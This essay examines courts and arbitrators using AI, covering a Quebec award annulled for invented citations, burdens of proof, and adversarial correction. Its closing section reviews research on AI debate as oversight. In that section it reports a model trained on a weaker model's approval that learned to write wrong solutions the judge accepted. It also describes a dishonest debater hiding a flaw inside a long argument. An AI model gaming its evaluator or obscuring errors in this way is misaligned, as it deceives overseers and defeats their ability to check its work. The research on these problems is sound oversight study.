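Quebec courts may not annul an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The association and Osman therefore argued that he had broken the agreed procedure by handing part of the decision to AI. Justice Martin Sheehan accepted this in April 2026. He gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not delegate the decision:

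- The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten people, and were entitled to a decision by the person they chose.
- Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people sometimes discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.
- Arbitrators must keep their deliberations confidential, which means not discussing the case with outsiders while they are deciding it.
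- People will stop trusting arbitration if they can't rely on its rules.

Even if Jeanniot reached his conclusion unaided and asked a chatbot only for authorities to support it, that would still be a serious failing on Sheehan's view of writing reasons, because looking for real authorities might have changed his mind.

The health body argued that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI, or even that the authorities were fictitious. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard applied, so the parties had to show only that these claims were more likely true than not. Anyone could confirm that the case numbers led to unrelated decisions. He inferred from the absence of any real authority that Jeanniot had delegated his role and failed to check the result.

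That inference goes partly beyond the evidence. Invented citations are good evidence that someone used AI and that nobody checked its output, but weaker evidence that the AI decided who should win. They also don't show whether the arbitrator or an assistant typed the request. Sheehan did not need to settle these questions, because an arbitrator who signs reasons without checking them, whoever wrote them, has failed to do what the parties appointed him to do.

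Sheehan refused to ban AI. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool, and compared it to accepting help from assistants, clerks, translators and colleagues, which arbitrators may do. The health body had cited cases in which Canada's Federal Court upheld immigration decisions made with the help of a program called Chinook. Sheehan found those cases different because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision, and the government described Chinook as a way of displaying files, without AI. He added that an award with a few false references, or one in which AI played a minor part, might survive a challenge.

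Sheehan also annulled this award without finding its result wrong. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar notice clause, so a careful arbitrator could perhaps have dismissed the claim on genuine authority. Sheehan found it sufficient that a party could reasonably believe a proper check would have made Jeanniot reconsider. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The ruling barely addresses disclosure. Osman and the association had also argued that Jeanniot denied them their right to be heard, but they dropped that argument at the hearing. The court therefore never decided whether an arbitrator who gets good advice from AI and checks it must show it to the parties before relying on it.

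### A challenge that never reached the question

An American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, might have tested a less obvious use of AI. LaPaglia, a video game buyer, had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the online game shop Steam. He asked a federal court in California to annul the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. The evidence was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write a short article, and had mentioned a coming trip to the Galápagos. His 29-page award came about two weeks after the final briefs and allegedly relied on facts not in the record. LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written a passage, and its response indicated that AI had.

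The court dismissed the case in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, and so never considered whether AI use would justify annulling an award.

Most of this evidence is weak. Many arbitrators write quickly before a holiday, and chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI-written text. A fact in the award with no source in the record is much better evidence that something went wrong, although the arbitrator could have misremembered the testimony. LaPaglia could not find out whether the cause was AI or faulty memory, because he could not see what the arbitrator had typed into an AI tool, if anything.

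### Why better models will leave fewer traces

These cases came to light because the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise. The state of Mississippi knew its opponents in court, so it noticed 11 people wrongly listed as plaintiffs. CorMedix's directors and officers knew what they had said, so they could recognise statements wrongly attributed to them. Orozco's lawyer in Colombia found a chatbot's pleasantries in a misfiled draft. Nobody in these cases discovered hidden AI use by recognising bad but plausible advice in an otherwise sound ruling.

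If the judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues were typical, about 1,070 active federal judges had used an AI tool in their work at least once by the end of 2025. By then, two judges had explained AI errors to the Senate. Most of the others probably did nothing wrong, but we can't work out from these two cases how many rulings rested on bad advice, because they include only blunders that somebody found and made public.

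A hypothetical example shows why this selection effect will grow. Suppose an older model misleads judges in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and 40 of those rulings contain an invented case or some other giveaway, leaving 60 hidden errors. A newer model misleads them in only 50 decisions, but only two of those rulings contain a giveaway, leaving 48 hidden errors. Someone counting only visible errors would see a 95% fall and conclude that the problem had almost disappeared, even though hidden errors had fallen by only 20%.

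The newer model in this example is still better for litigants, because it misleads fewer judges. The improvement could disappear if judges trust it more and ask it harder questions, or use it more often. If they consulted the newer model in 2,000 decisions at the same rates, it would cause 96 hidden errors, more than the older model did.

Detection also depends on whether the parties have the means to check the ruling. Those who found the errors in these cases included a state government and a company's leadership represented by a large law firm. The homeowner might not have a lawyer to look up every case cited in the ruling.

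The reforms that followed these cases target the errors that people found. Wingate's staff print the cases they cite, and Neals has banned generative AI for research and drafting. Printing cases would not have exposed the false belief about clay, because there was no case to print. A ban might have prevented the question, but Neals's intern had already ignored one. A ban also does little if AI is built into ordinary research tools, as Neals acknowledged in his letter.

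### Who should have to prove what

Someone who suspects that a judge or arbitrator relied on AI has to show that it happened, what answer the AI gave and that it mattered. The decision maker has nearly all the evidence about the first two, so expecting the losing party to prove them would be unfair. But if an accusation alone were enough, many losing parties would make one.

A workable rule would require the losing party to point to something specific in the ruling, such as an invented case or an unexplained fact from outside the record. Speed, bland prose or a chatbot's opinion of the text would not be enough. The court or arbitral institution would then have to produce the log of AI consultations or a signed statement that nobody used AI on the case. If a required log is missing, the reviewing court could presume that AI supplied the suspicious passage.

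This wouldn't require anyone to question a judge about his reasoning, and a reviewing judge could first remove anything in the log that revealed only private deliberation. Some suspicions would prove unfounded, since a judge can copy an invented case from a lawyer's brief and fail to check it without having taken any secret advice. Sheehan's observation about where the other references appeared in Jeanniot's award is useful here because it points to the arbitrator, not the parties, as the source.

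None of this helps the homeowner, who has nothing suspicious to point to. A burden of proof matters only after someone has noticed something, so it cannot replace a duty to disclose advice before the ruling. If the judge used a system that keeps logs, random checks by someone outside the judge's chambers could find some cases that the parties can't.

Whether the advice affected the decision is a separate question. In American civil appeals, the side attacking a ruling usually has to show that an error harmed it. In criminal cases, the prosecution must generally prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a constitutional error was harmless. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that, during the argument in Wingate's case, one appeal judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That question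 was closer to the criminal rule, but it was not a ruling on who bears the burden.

When a judge receives undisclosed AI advice on a disputed point, the side defending the ruling should have to show that the advice made no difference. Neither side can prove what was in the judge's mind, but the defending side can point to evidence in the record that would have led to the same result. In the wall case, the insurer could not show that the chatbot's answer made no difference, because the judge's inference depended on it. The insurer could have done so if three engineers had testified that the wall had been failing for years.

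### What remedy fits harmless use

Most AI use by judges will be harmless, and courts should not reopen those cases. If the homeowner discovered that the judge had used a chatbot only to shorten his paragraphs, she should get no remedy, even if he had broken a local rule about approved software. His court's administrators should deal with that breach. Quebec's test for arbitration awards leads to much the same result. A court excuses a trivial irregularity that could not have affected the outcome. Otherwise, it must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award.

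The remedy is less clear when the AI answer was correct but the judge should have disclosed it. Kanda's case suggests setting the decision aside without asking whether the hidden material did harm. Sheehan thought an appeal court might instead uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite the fault, though he didn't have to decide the point. A sensible compromise is to show the loser the question and answer and give her a short time to reply. If she has nothing to say that could change the result, the ruling stands and the winner doesn't have to start again.

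The judge who made the ruling could often consider her reply, but he may find it hard to be open-minded about a conclusion he has already defended in writing. Neals reached the same result when he reissued his opinion. That result may well have been right, but the CorMedix defendants had to trust that a judge who had already ruled against them had thought about it afresh. Under one of its tests for reassigning a case, the Fifth Circuit considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty putting his earlier views out of his mind. The same judge can reconsider a minor point at little risk, but the wall case depended on one fact, so a different judge would be safer.

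If AI made the decision, or wrote reasons that nobody checked, a new decision maker should start again, as in Quebec. A chance to comment on the output doesn't give the parties the human judgment they were entitled to. Starting again causes delay and repeats work. Osman had to choose another arbitrator five years after its dispute began in 2021, and the health body had to reargue a point it had won. It would be fair for an arbitrator in this position to return the fee, since the parties paid for a decision they didn't get.

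If any admitted use of AI undid a ruling, judges would have a strong reason not to admit it. Courts should therefore treat a judge who promptly reports an undisclosed consultation more leniently than one who waits for a party to find it. They should discipline judges for concealment, since that takes nothing from the winning party.

Whatever else a court does, it should leave a faulty order on the public docket, marked "withdrawn" on every page. That would address Wingate's concern that someone might cite the order, and an appeal court wouldn't have to rely on a party having saved a copy.

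## How well opposing lawyers and experts expose bad advice

Disclosure helps a losing party only if someone finds the mistake and the decision maker corrects it. In the wall case this looks easy, because the homeowner's engineer already knows about the drain. Most parties don't start with that kind of knowledge. Courts have relied for decades on opposing lawyers to expose weak technical evidence, often with poor results, especially in forensic science.

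### Four steps from disclosure to correction

Suppose the judge sends both sides his question and the chatbot's answer a week before he rules. The error will survive unless four things happen:

1. Motive: somebody wants the advice to be wrong and thinks an objection is worth the trouble.
2. Skill and money: that person, or someone she can pay, knows enough to see the mistake.
3. Access to the means of testing: she can get the documents, data or software that would prove it.
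4. A receptive judge: he reads the objection and changes his mind if it is right.

Because all four must happen, their chances multiply. With invented chances of 95% for motive, 60% for skill and money, 80% for access and 70% for the judge, the error has a 32% chance of being corrected, close to the 30% in the earlier calculation of what a notice is worth. If the homeowner can't afford an engineer and the chance for skill and money falls to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 5%, and even a perfectly open-minded judge could raise it only to about 8%.

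### Parties who never object

A party who is about to lose usually has reason to object, but many never appear. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When a defendant doesn't respond, court staff check the creditor's papers themselves, spending about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 cases that creditors had won and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on, and 10% should have ended in a smaller award. Disclosing AI advice in such cases would achieve almost nothing, because nobody would read it unless the court appointed someone to object.

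Lawyers may also hesitate to criticize a judge's question to a chatbot. They routinely attack the other side's expert, but they may soon have to appear before the same judge again.

Sometimes a party has a lawyer and a motive to find an error, and still misses it. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two non-existent cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. Her client appealed. The appeal court agreed that the trial court was wrong to rely on the fake cases, but held that he had forfeited the complaint because his lawyer had failed to object and had put them in her draft.

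That ruling implies that once a judge has shown the parties his AI advice, an appeal court may hold their silence against them. A homeowner who couldn't afford to have the advice checked might then be worse off than one who later discovered that the judge had consulted an AI without disclosing it. Courts should not treat silence from someone without a lawyer as agreement.

### What happened with forensic science

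Criminal trials offer the closest record of how lawyers deal with technical evidence they can challenge. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA tests later cleared. They looked for invalid testimony, meaning conclusions that misstated the data or had no data to support them. Prosecution analysts gave such testimony in 82 of the trials (60%). The problem was widespread, with 72 analysts from 25 states involved in those trials. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid parts and rarely had experts of their own. When defence lawyers did object, judges seldom did anything about it.

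Some of the mistakes were simple. At Gary Dotson's rape trial in 1979, an analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. The analyst didn't mention that the victim had type B blood too. The type B traces could have been hers, so the semen could have come from any man. One question about the victim's blood type might have exposed the omission. The answer about clay also left out the one fact that changed its meaning.

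In other trials, a more skilled lawyer would not have helped. A police analyst told the jury at Gene Bibbins's trial in Louisiana that a fingerprint from the crime scene was unusable and that the state laboratory agreed. But the laboratory had found that the print was not Bibbins's. His lawyer could hardly question the analyst about the laboratory's report without knowing that it existed.

Garrett and Neufeld warn that their sample can't show how common invalid testimony is, because it contains only wrongful convictions, mostly for rape and mostly from the 1980s. The sample also makes cross-examination look less effective than it is. When a defence lawyer discredited a bad analyst, the jury probably acquitted, so the case isn't in the sample. The transcripts show that lawyers can repeatedly miss simple errors, but not that they usually do.

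The National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, written by a committee of scientists and lawyers and published the same year, reached a broader conclusion. According to a summary by the Gallagher Law Library (2009), the committee examined the rules of evidence, the standards for appeals, the adversary process and the scientific knowledge of judges and lawyers, among other things. The committee found the whole legal regime "inadequate to the task of curing the documented ills" of forensic science. Harry Edwards, the federal appeal judge who co-chaired it, says in PBS's *How Reliable Is Forensic Evidence in Court?*, "You're not going to find scientific truth in the adversarial process."

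Edwards was talking about whether a method works at all, and finding that out takes laboratories and years of research. The homeowner has an easier job because she only has to prove that the chatbot's answer about this wall is wrong, not anything about chatbots in general.

But an opponent can't expose a mistake that every expert in the field shares. Criminal Legal News' *Report Finds Bad Forensic Evidence Leads to More Wrongful Convictions* describes a later study in which most errors in hair comparison met the standards of their time. A defence expert from the same field would probably have agreed with the prosecution's expert. Similarly, the homeowner could check the judge's chatbot against five others and still miss a mistake they all share.

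### Whether criticism sharpens judgment or only breeds doubt

Under *Daubert*, courts rely on cross-examination to expose weak science that a judge lets in. Psychologists have tested whether this works by giving mock jurors a trial to read and varying the quality of the research behind an expert's opinion. For example, the study may lack a control group to compare its results with. In *Expert Evidence*, a summary of her work with Bradley McAuliff and others, Kovera concludes that jurors and lawyers tend to miss such flaws and that cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors better at noticing them.

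Some evidence suggests that cross-examination works. *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) reports the finding stated in its title. But Austin's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, which Kovera supervised, found that scientifically informed questioning did not help jurors. Perhaps cross-examination works when a lawyer can explain the flaw in one sentence, as with a missing control group or a blocked drain.

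In a 2008 study by Kovera and Levett, testimony from an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the experts but did not help them tell sound research from flawed research. The jurors read a trial in which the defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in some versions criticised the research methods. Jurors voted guilty more often when there was a prosecution expert, whether or not the defence's research was sound and whether or not the prosecution's expert had discussed its methods.

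In an experiment that looks more encouraging, 155 participants judged a mock sexual assault trial that included invalid hair evidence. They acquitted more often when a defence expert criticised the evidence, while instructions from the judge made no difference. But the hair evidence was invalid in every version of the trial, so general distrust of experts would have produced the same result.

If criticism has the same effect on AI advice, judges will discard right answers along with wrong ones, even though adversarial procedure is meant to help them tell the two apart.

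Unlike jurors, judges have legal training, must usually give reasons, and can read a written objection twice, all of which should help. But their training may not help much with science. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes an experiment in which Florida judges read about research that an expert planned to present in a workplace harassment case. They were as willing to admit flawed versions of the research as the sound one. Nobody had pointed out the flaws to them, so the experiment didn't test whether judges listen to a correction. Experience doesn't always protect judges against irrelevant influences either. Sympathy for the defendant influenced them in the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran reused.

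The judge in the wall case also has a stake that no mock juror had, because the homeowner is criticising the judge's own research. The juror experiments may therefore overstate how open the judge would be to that criticism.

### Do judges follow machines too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. If judges are prone to it, even a good objection may fail. The best evidence on whether they are comes from experiments with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on an arrested person's age and criminal history. It comes with a recommendation on whether to release the person or require cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the assessment.

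*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) found little overall effect in early data from the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined the Wisconsin decisions more closely, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a larger trial in Utah. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

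| Place and recommendation | Judge required cash bail without seeing the score | Judge required cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, release | 15% | 11% |
| Wisconsin, cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, release | 80% | 72% |

The judges moved towards the recommendations but often did not follow them. In Utah, they still required cash bail from about seven in ten people whom the score recommended releasing. These judges decided from paper files without hearing from either side, so nobody was there to warn them against the score. Even a small influence can be unhelpful. In Wisconsin, the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and used alone it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

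Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and found that such tools have had at most modest effects, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. However, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a trial's design may itself affect how judges respond. For example, a judge who sees a score in every case may treat it differently from one who sees it in half of them.

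These results are reassuring about risk scores but much less so about chatbots. A bail judge has made the same kind of decision hundreds of times and receives a score she didn't ask for, whereas the judge in the wall case had no view of his own to weigh against the chatbot's fluent answer. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a model's calculation of rent to documents that nobody disputed. This incident shows that an official can follow a model even when better evidence is available, but one case can't show how often this happens.

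Worledge and colleagues tested something closer to a judge's use of AI. They had 66 law students review debt cases, some with an AI assistant that advised whether each legal requirement was met. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

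The study's conditions favoured careful use. The students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, compared with the four minutes court staff spend, and the assistant quoted the passages behind each recommendation. The researchers cite earlier work in which people relied too heavily on an AI system's explanation of its reasoning, but less so when they could check its answer against evidence. The judge in the wall case was given an explanation but had nothing to check it against.

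Models can also sound confident when they are wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong legal verdicts with a confidence of at least nine out of ten. The same researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. This may be because being fooled teaches people to check, but people who check also find more fabrications.

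Appeal rates are an even weaker sign that judges are using AI well. In the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, appeals fell slightly where more judges had the tool and training in its use. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) take this as a sign that quality did not suffer. They may be right, but a party can appeal only against mistakes she can see. The training itself is more promising, because it moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving a text, which left less bad advice for an opponent to find.

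### Corrections that arrive after the advice

By the time the homeowner objects, the judge has read that clay takes years. Two biases could lead the judge to stick with that answer. Anchoring pulls people towards the first figure they hear, and confirmation bias leads them to favour evidence that fits what they already think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments that found both in jurors and professional judges. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible Judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing affected decisions.

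None of these experiments gave judges AI advice and then corrected it, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain after a correction. That probably depends on what the correction says. If the homeowner's lawyer writes only that chatbots make mistakes, the judge still has no figure in mind except "years". If her engineer writes that the wall fell within days because the drain was blocked, and attaches a photograph, the judge has a better explanation to replace it with. Lawyers and experts who object to advice should therefore also give the right answer whenever they can.

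A judge who hears both sides may not weigh both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 bail study in which judges claimed to consider many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. This is another reason to let the parties see the question before the judge asks it.

### Errors that opponents do catch

Opponents are good at finding invented citations, which are easy to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Opponents also exposed the faulty orders by Judges Neals and Wingate.

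Courts have begun to penalise lawyers who don't check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal reports that a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed them. A Minnesota court complained that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases.

These counts don't measure what share of errors opponents catch. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives an April 2026 count from the same kind of tracker, which attributed incidents to 509 lawyers, 803 people without lawyers and only 16 judges. Judges may make fewer such mistakes, or fewer people may check their work.

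AI can also reduce the work needed to challenge advice. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in extracts from real legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the errors. It did well on non-existent cases but found only 53% of wrong page references. Judging from its combined score for accuracy and completeness, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a person still had to check each one. Newer models would probably do better, though some failures occurred because the system couldn't access paid databases.

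The debt experiment supports the same conclusion. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students working alone caught 61% of these cases, while students with the assistant caught 94%. The sample is small, but a debtor's lawyer could use the same kind of tool to challenge a creditor's claim or a judge's AI summary.

The threat of challenge might also prevent errors. A judge who knows that the homeowner's lawyer will read his prompt has a good reason to mention the drain. The experience with lawyers is discouraging, though. Their opponents have always been able to read what they file, and courts have publicly fined them since 2023, yet the number of incidents keeps growing. Some of that growth reflects wider use of AI. Judges may also respond more strongly than lawyers to the threat of challenge, since they have fewer deadlines set by others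 and more reputation to lose.

### People without lawyers

Worledge and colleagues note that about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. When such a person fails to expose bad advice, the reason is nearly always a lack of skill and money. She has every reason to object and may know the crucial fact, but she may not realise that it matters or know how to prove it. Liu and colleagues add that people without lawyers lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases.

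A free chatbot could probably give the homeowner a useful paragraph if she told it about the blocked drain and asked what was wrong with the judge's answer. But if she repeated the judge's question without mentioning the drain, it would probably agree with him, and she might give up. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises a related worry, that a model will accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build its answer on it. Even a useful paragraph is not evidence, and the insurer can pay an engineer to dispute it, while she has only her chatbot's answer to set against the one the judge got from his.

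Disclosure could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor parties. An insurer will find the errors that hurt it and leave alone those that help it, so the remaining errors will tend to favour the side with more money. That is still better than secrecy, under which neither side can correct anything. A judge can narrow the gap by explaining in plain words what he has taken from the AI answer. He can then ask the homeowner whether anything about her wall makes it wrong, a question she could answer without a lawyer.

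### Which errors a challenge catches

The ratings in this table are estimates, and they assume that the judge has disclosed the advice before ruling.

| Error in the advice | What an opponent needs to expose it | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | A free search | High |
| False statement about what a party did | Her own knowledge | High |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Time to read it, and sometimes a paid database | Good with a lawyer |
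| General fact that doesn't fit this dispute | An expert, or a witness who knows the missing detail | Good with an expert, poor without |
| Omission from a summary | The summary, and time to compare it with the transcript | Moderate |
| Slanted weighing of the evidence | The full log and many reruns | Low |
| Mistake that experts or models share | New research | Very low |

Opposing lawyers and experts are best at exposing bad advice when they can point to outside evidence that contradicts it, such as a photograph or a search that fails to find a source the advice cites. They struggle most when the advice emphasizes the wrong things or repeats a common mistaken belief, because the judge can treat their objection as just another opinion.

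Money matters most for the cases in the middle of the table, where an expert or a few hours of reading would settle the point. The judge created that expense by asking the question, so it would be fair for the court to pay a modest fixed fee for any objection he accepts. A homeowner could then find an engineer willing to review one paragraph about clay.

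## Whether AI systems arguing against each other help a judge

Many homeowners can't afford an engineer, but an AI system can write an objection to another system's answer in seconds, for almost nothing. Since 2018, researchers working on how to supervise AI have studied a version of this called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge in their experiments is usually a paid participant or another AI model.

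### How a debate runs

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction stories in five steps:

1. The researchers choose a question about a long story, with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.
2. They give the story to two copies of a model and assign each copy an answer to defend. The judge never sees the story.
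3. Both copies write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They may quote the story, and a program marks each quotation that matches the text as verified.
4. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for three rounds in all.
5. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

In the wall case, one model would argue that the wall had been failing for years and the other that a week of rain had brought it down. Both would quote from the engineers' reports, and the judge would read the exchange before deciding.

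### Why the false side should be harder to argue

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because a liar has to stay consistent with every fact the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Suppose an adviser claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $5 million, and the judge has time to read only one. The opponent asks the adviser for the totals of the first and second halves. If the overall total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, the total for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent asks the adviser to split that half the same way. After ten splits, only one invoice is in dispute, and the judge can read it.

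Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and proved a general version of this. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if neither made a mistake. The judge could never work this out alone, but could watch two perfect debaters play the game and see who wins. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the debate, much as the judge above needed only ten splits for 1,024 invoices.

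The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the final check. It also applies only to questions that break down into steps with right answers. This covers adding up invoices but not deciding whether a witness is believable. The proof is therefore a reason to try debate, but only experiments can show whether it works with real models and fallible judges.

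### The first experiments

The table shows how often the judges in the story experiment picked the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the judge had | AI models judging | People judging |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One AI adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| An AI debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having each write several arguments and submit the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as proponents of debate had hoped.

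These judges needed help because the researchers had hidden the story from them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random. Judges also did better with debate than alone when a text was hidden from them, but the results on the other tasks were mixed.

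A court judge who hasn't read the whole transcript is in a similar position to a judge in an experiment who can't see the story being debated. Merlin's summary of kerbside voting left out that it could take 45 minutes. A second model with the same transcript, told to argue that the process was slow, would have had a reason to quote that figure, and software could have checked the quotation against the transcript. The early experiments support this use of debate best. They provide less evidence on the question of clay, where the debaters might have no document to quote.

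### Experiments with people who start out wrong

Judges often have prior beliefs about a case, and two later experiments tested whether debate can correct them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned side.

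The single adviser did the most harm when it contradicted someone who was right. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued against a person's correct answer, and the person gave up that answer in about half of them. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of all sessions with a single adviser ended with the person switching from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate's advantage was smaller among the sceptics and could have been due to chance.

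Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used obscure scientific and technical topics and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of their 507 participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and judged alone, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser. Because the debate group started ten points lower, it finished only about nine points ahead. Its final accuracy was not far above a coin toss, so we shouldn't expect a debate to make a judge who knows nothing about the subject reliable.

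Discussing a debate in small groups after reading it didn't improve participants' accuracy, which stayed at about 62–63%. Combining independent votes, with more weight given to confident participants, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. An appeal court with three judges might therefore learn more if each judge wrote down a view of the AI arguments before they met.

All these experiments make debate look better than it would in practice, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot consulted by a judge is meant to answer correctly, and usually does on easy questions. In the test with hidden contract clauses, the models were right 88% of the time, so a judge who simply followed them would have been too. Kenton and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024 by letting the models choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted the wrong answer less often after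 a debate than after hearing one adviser. But we don't know how much a debate adds to the advice of a good model giving its best answer.

None of these experiments used practising judges or lawyers as the judges. The participants also had nothing at stake beyond their pay.

### When another model does the judging

Results are much less consistent when the judge is an AI model, such as a cheap one that courts with thousands of small claims might use. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

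*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers part of an explanation: debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic points out. A judge that already gets most answers right has little room to improve, and debate can still lead it to a wrong answer.

Debate may be more useful earlier, while a developer is training the adviser. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, the weaker model went on judging about as well as before. Peak accuracy was 74.7%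 with the critic and 72.6% without it. A court can't train its own models this way, but it could ask a supplier whether it uses debate in training.

### Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The invoices were easy because the opponent could always tell which half was wrong. A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. Both sides may then know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

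Lawyers will recognise this problem from expert reports on damages. Suppose a report's conclusion depends on 200 independent assumptions, all of which must hold. If each is 99.95% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each is 99.5% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. No cross-examiner could show that a particular assumption is 99.5% likely rather than 99.95%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with such arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so the prover bears something like a burden of proof for its complicated argument.

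The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities change slightly. The report with 200 assumptions would fail that requirement even if it were correct. An early version of the proof defined the requirement incorrectly, which the researchers have since fixed. The theorem is about idealised debaters, but a court could apply the principle now. If an AI answer depends on a long chain of steps that the other side can't test, the judge should give it little weight, even if nobody has found a mistake in it.

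### Persuasive style against the facts

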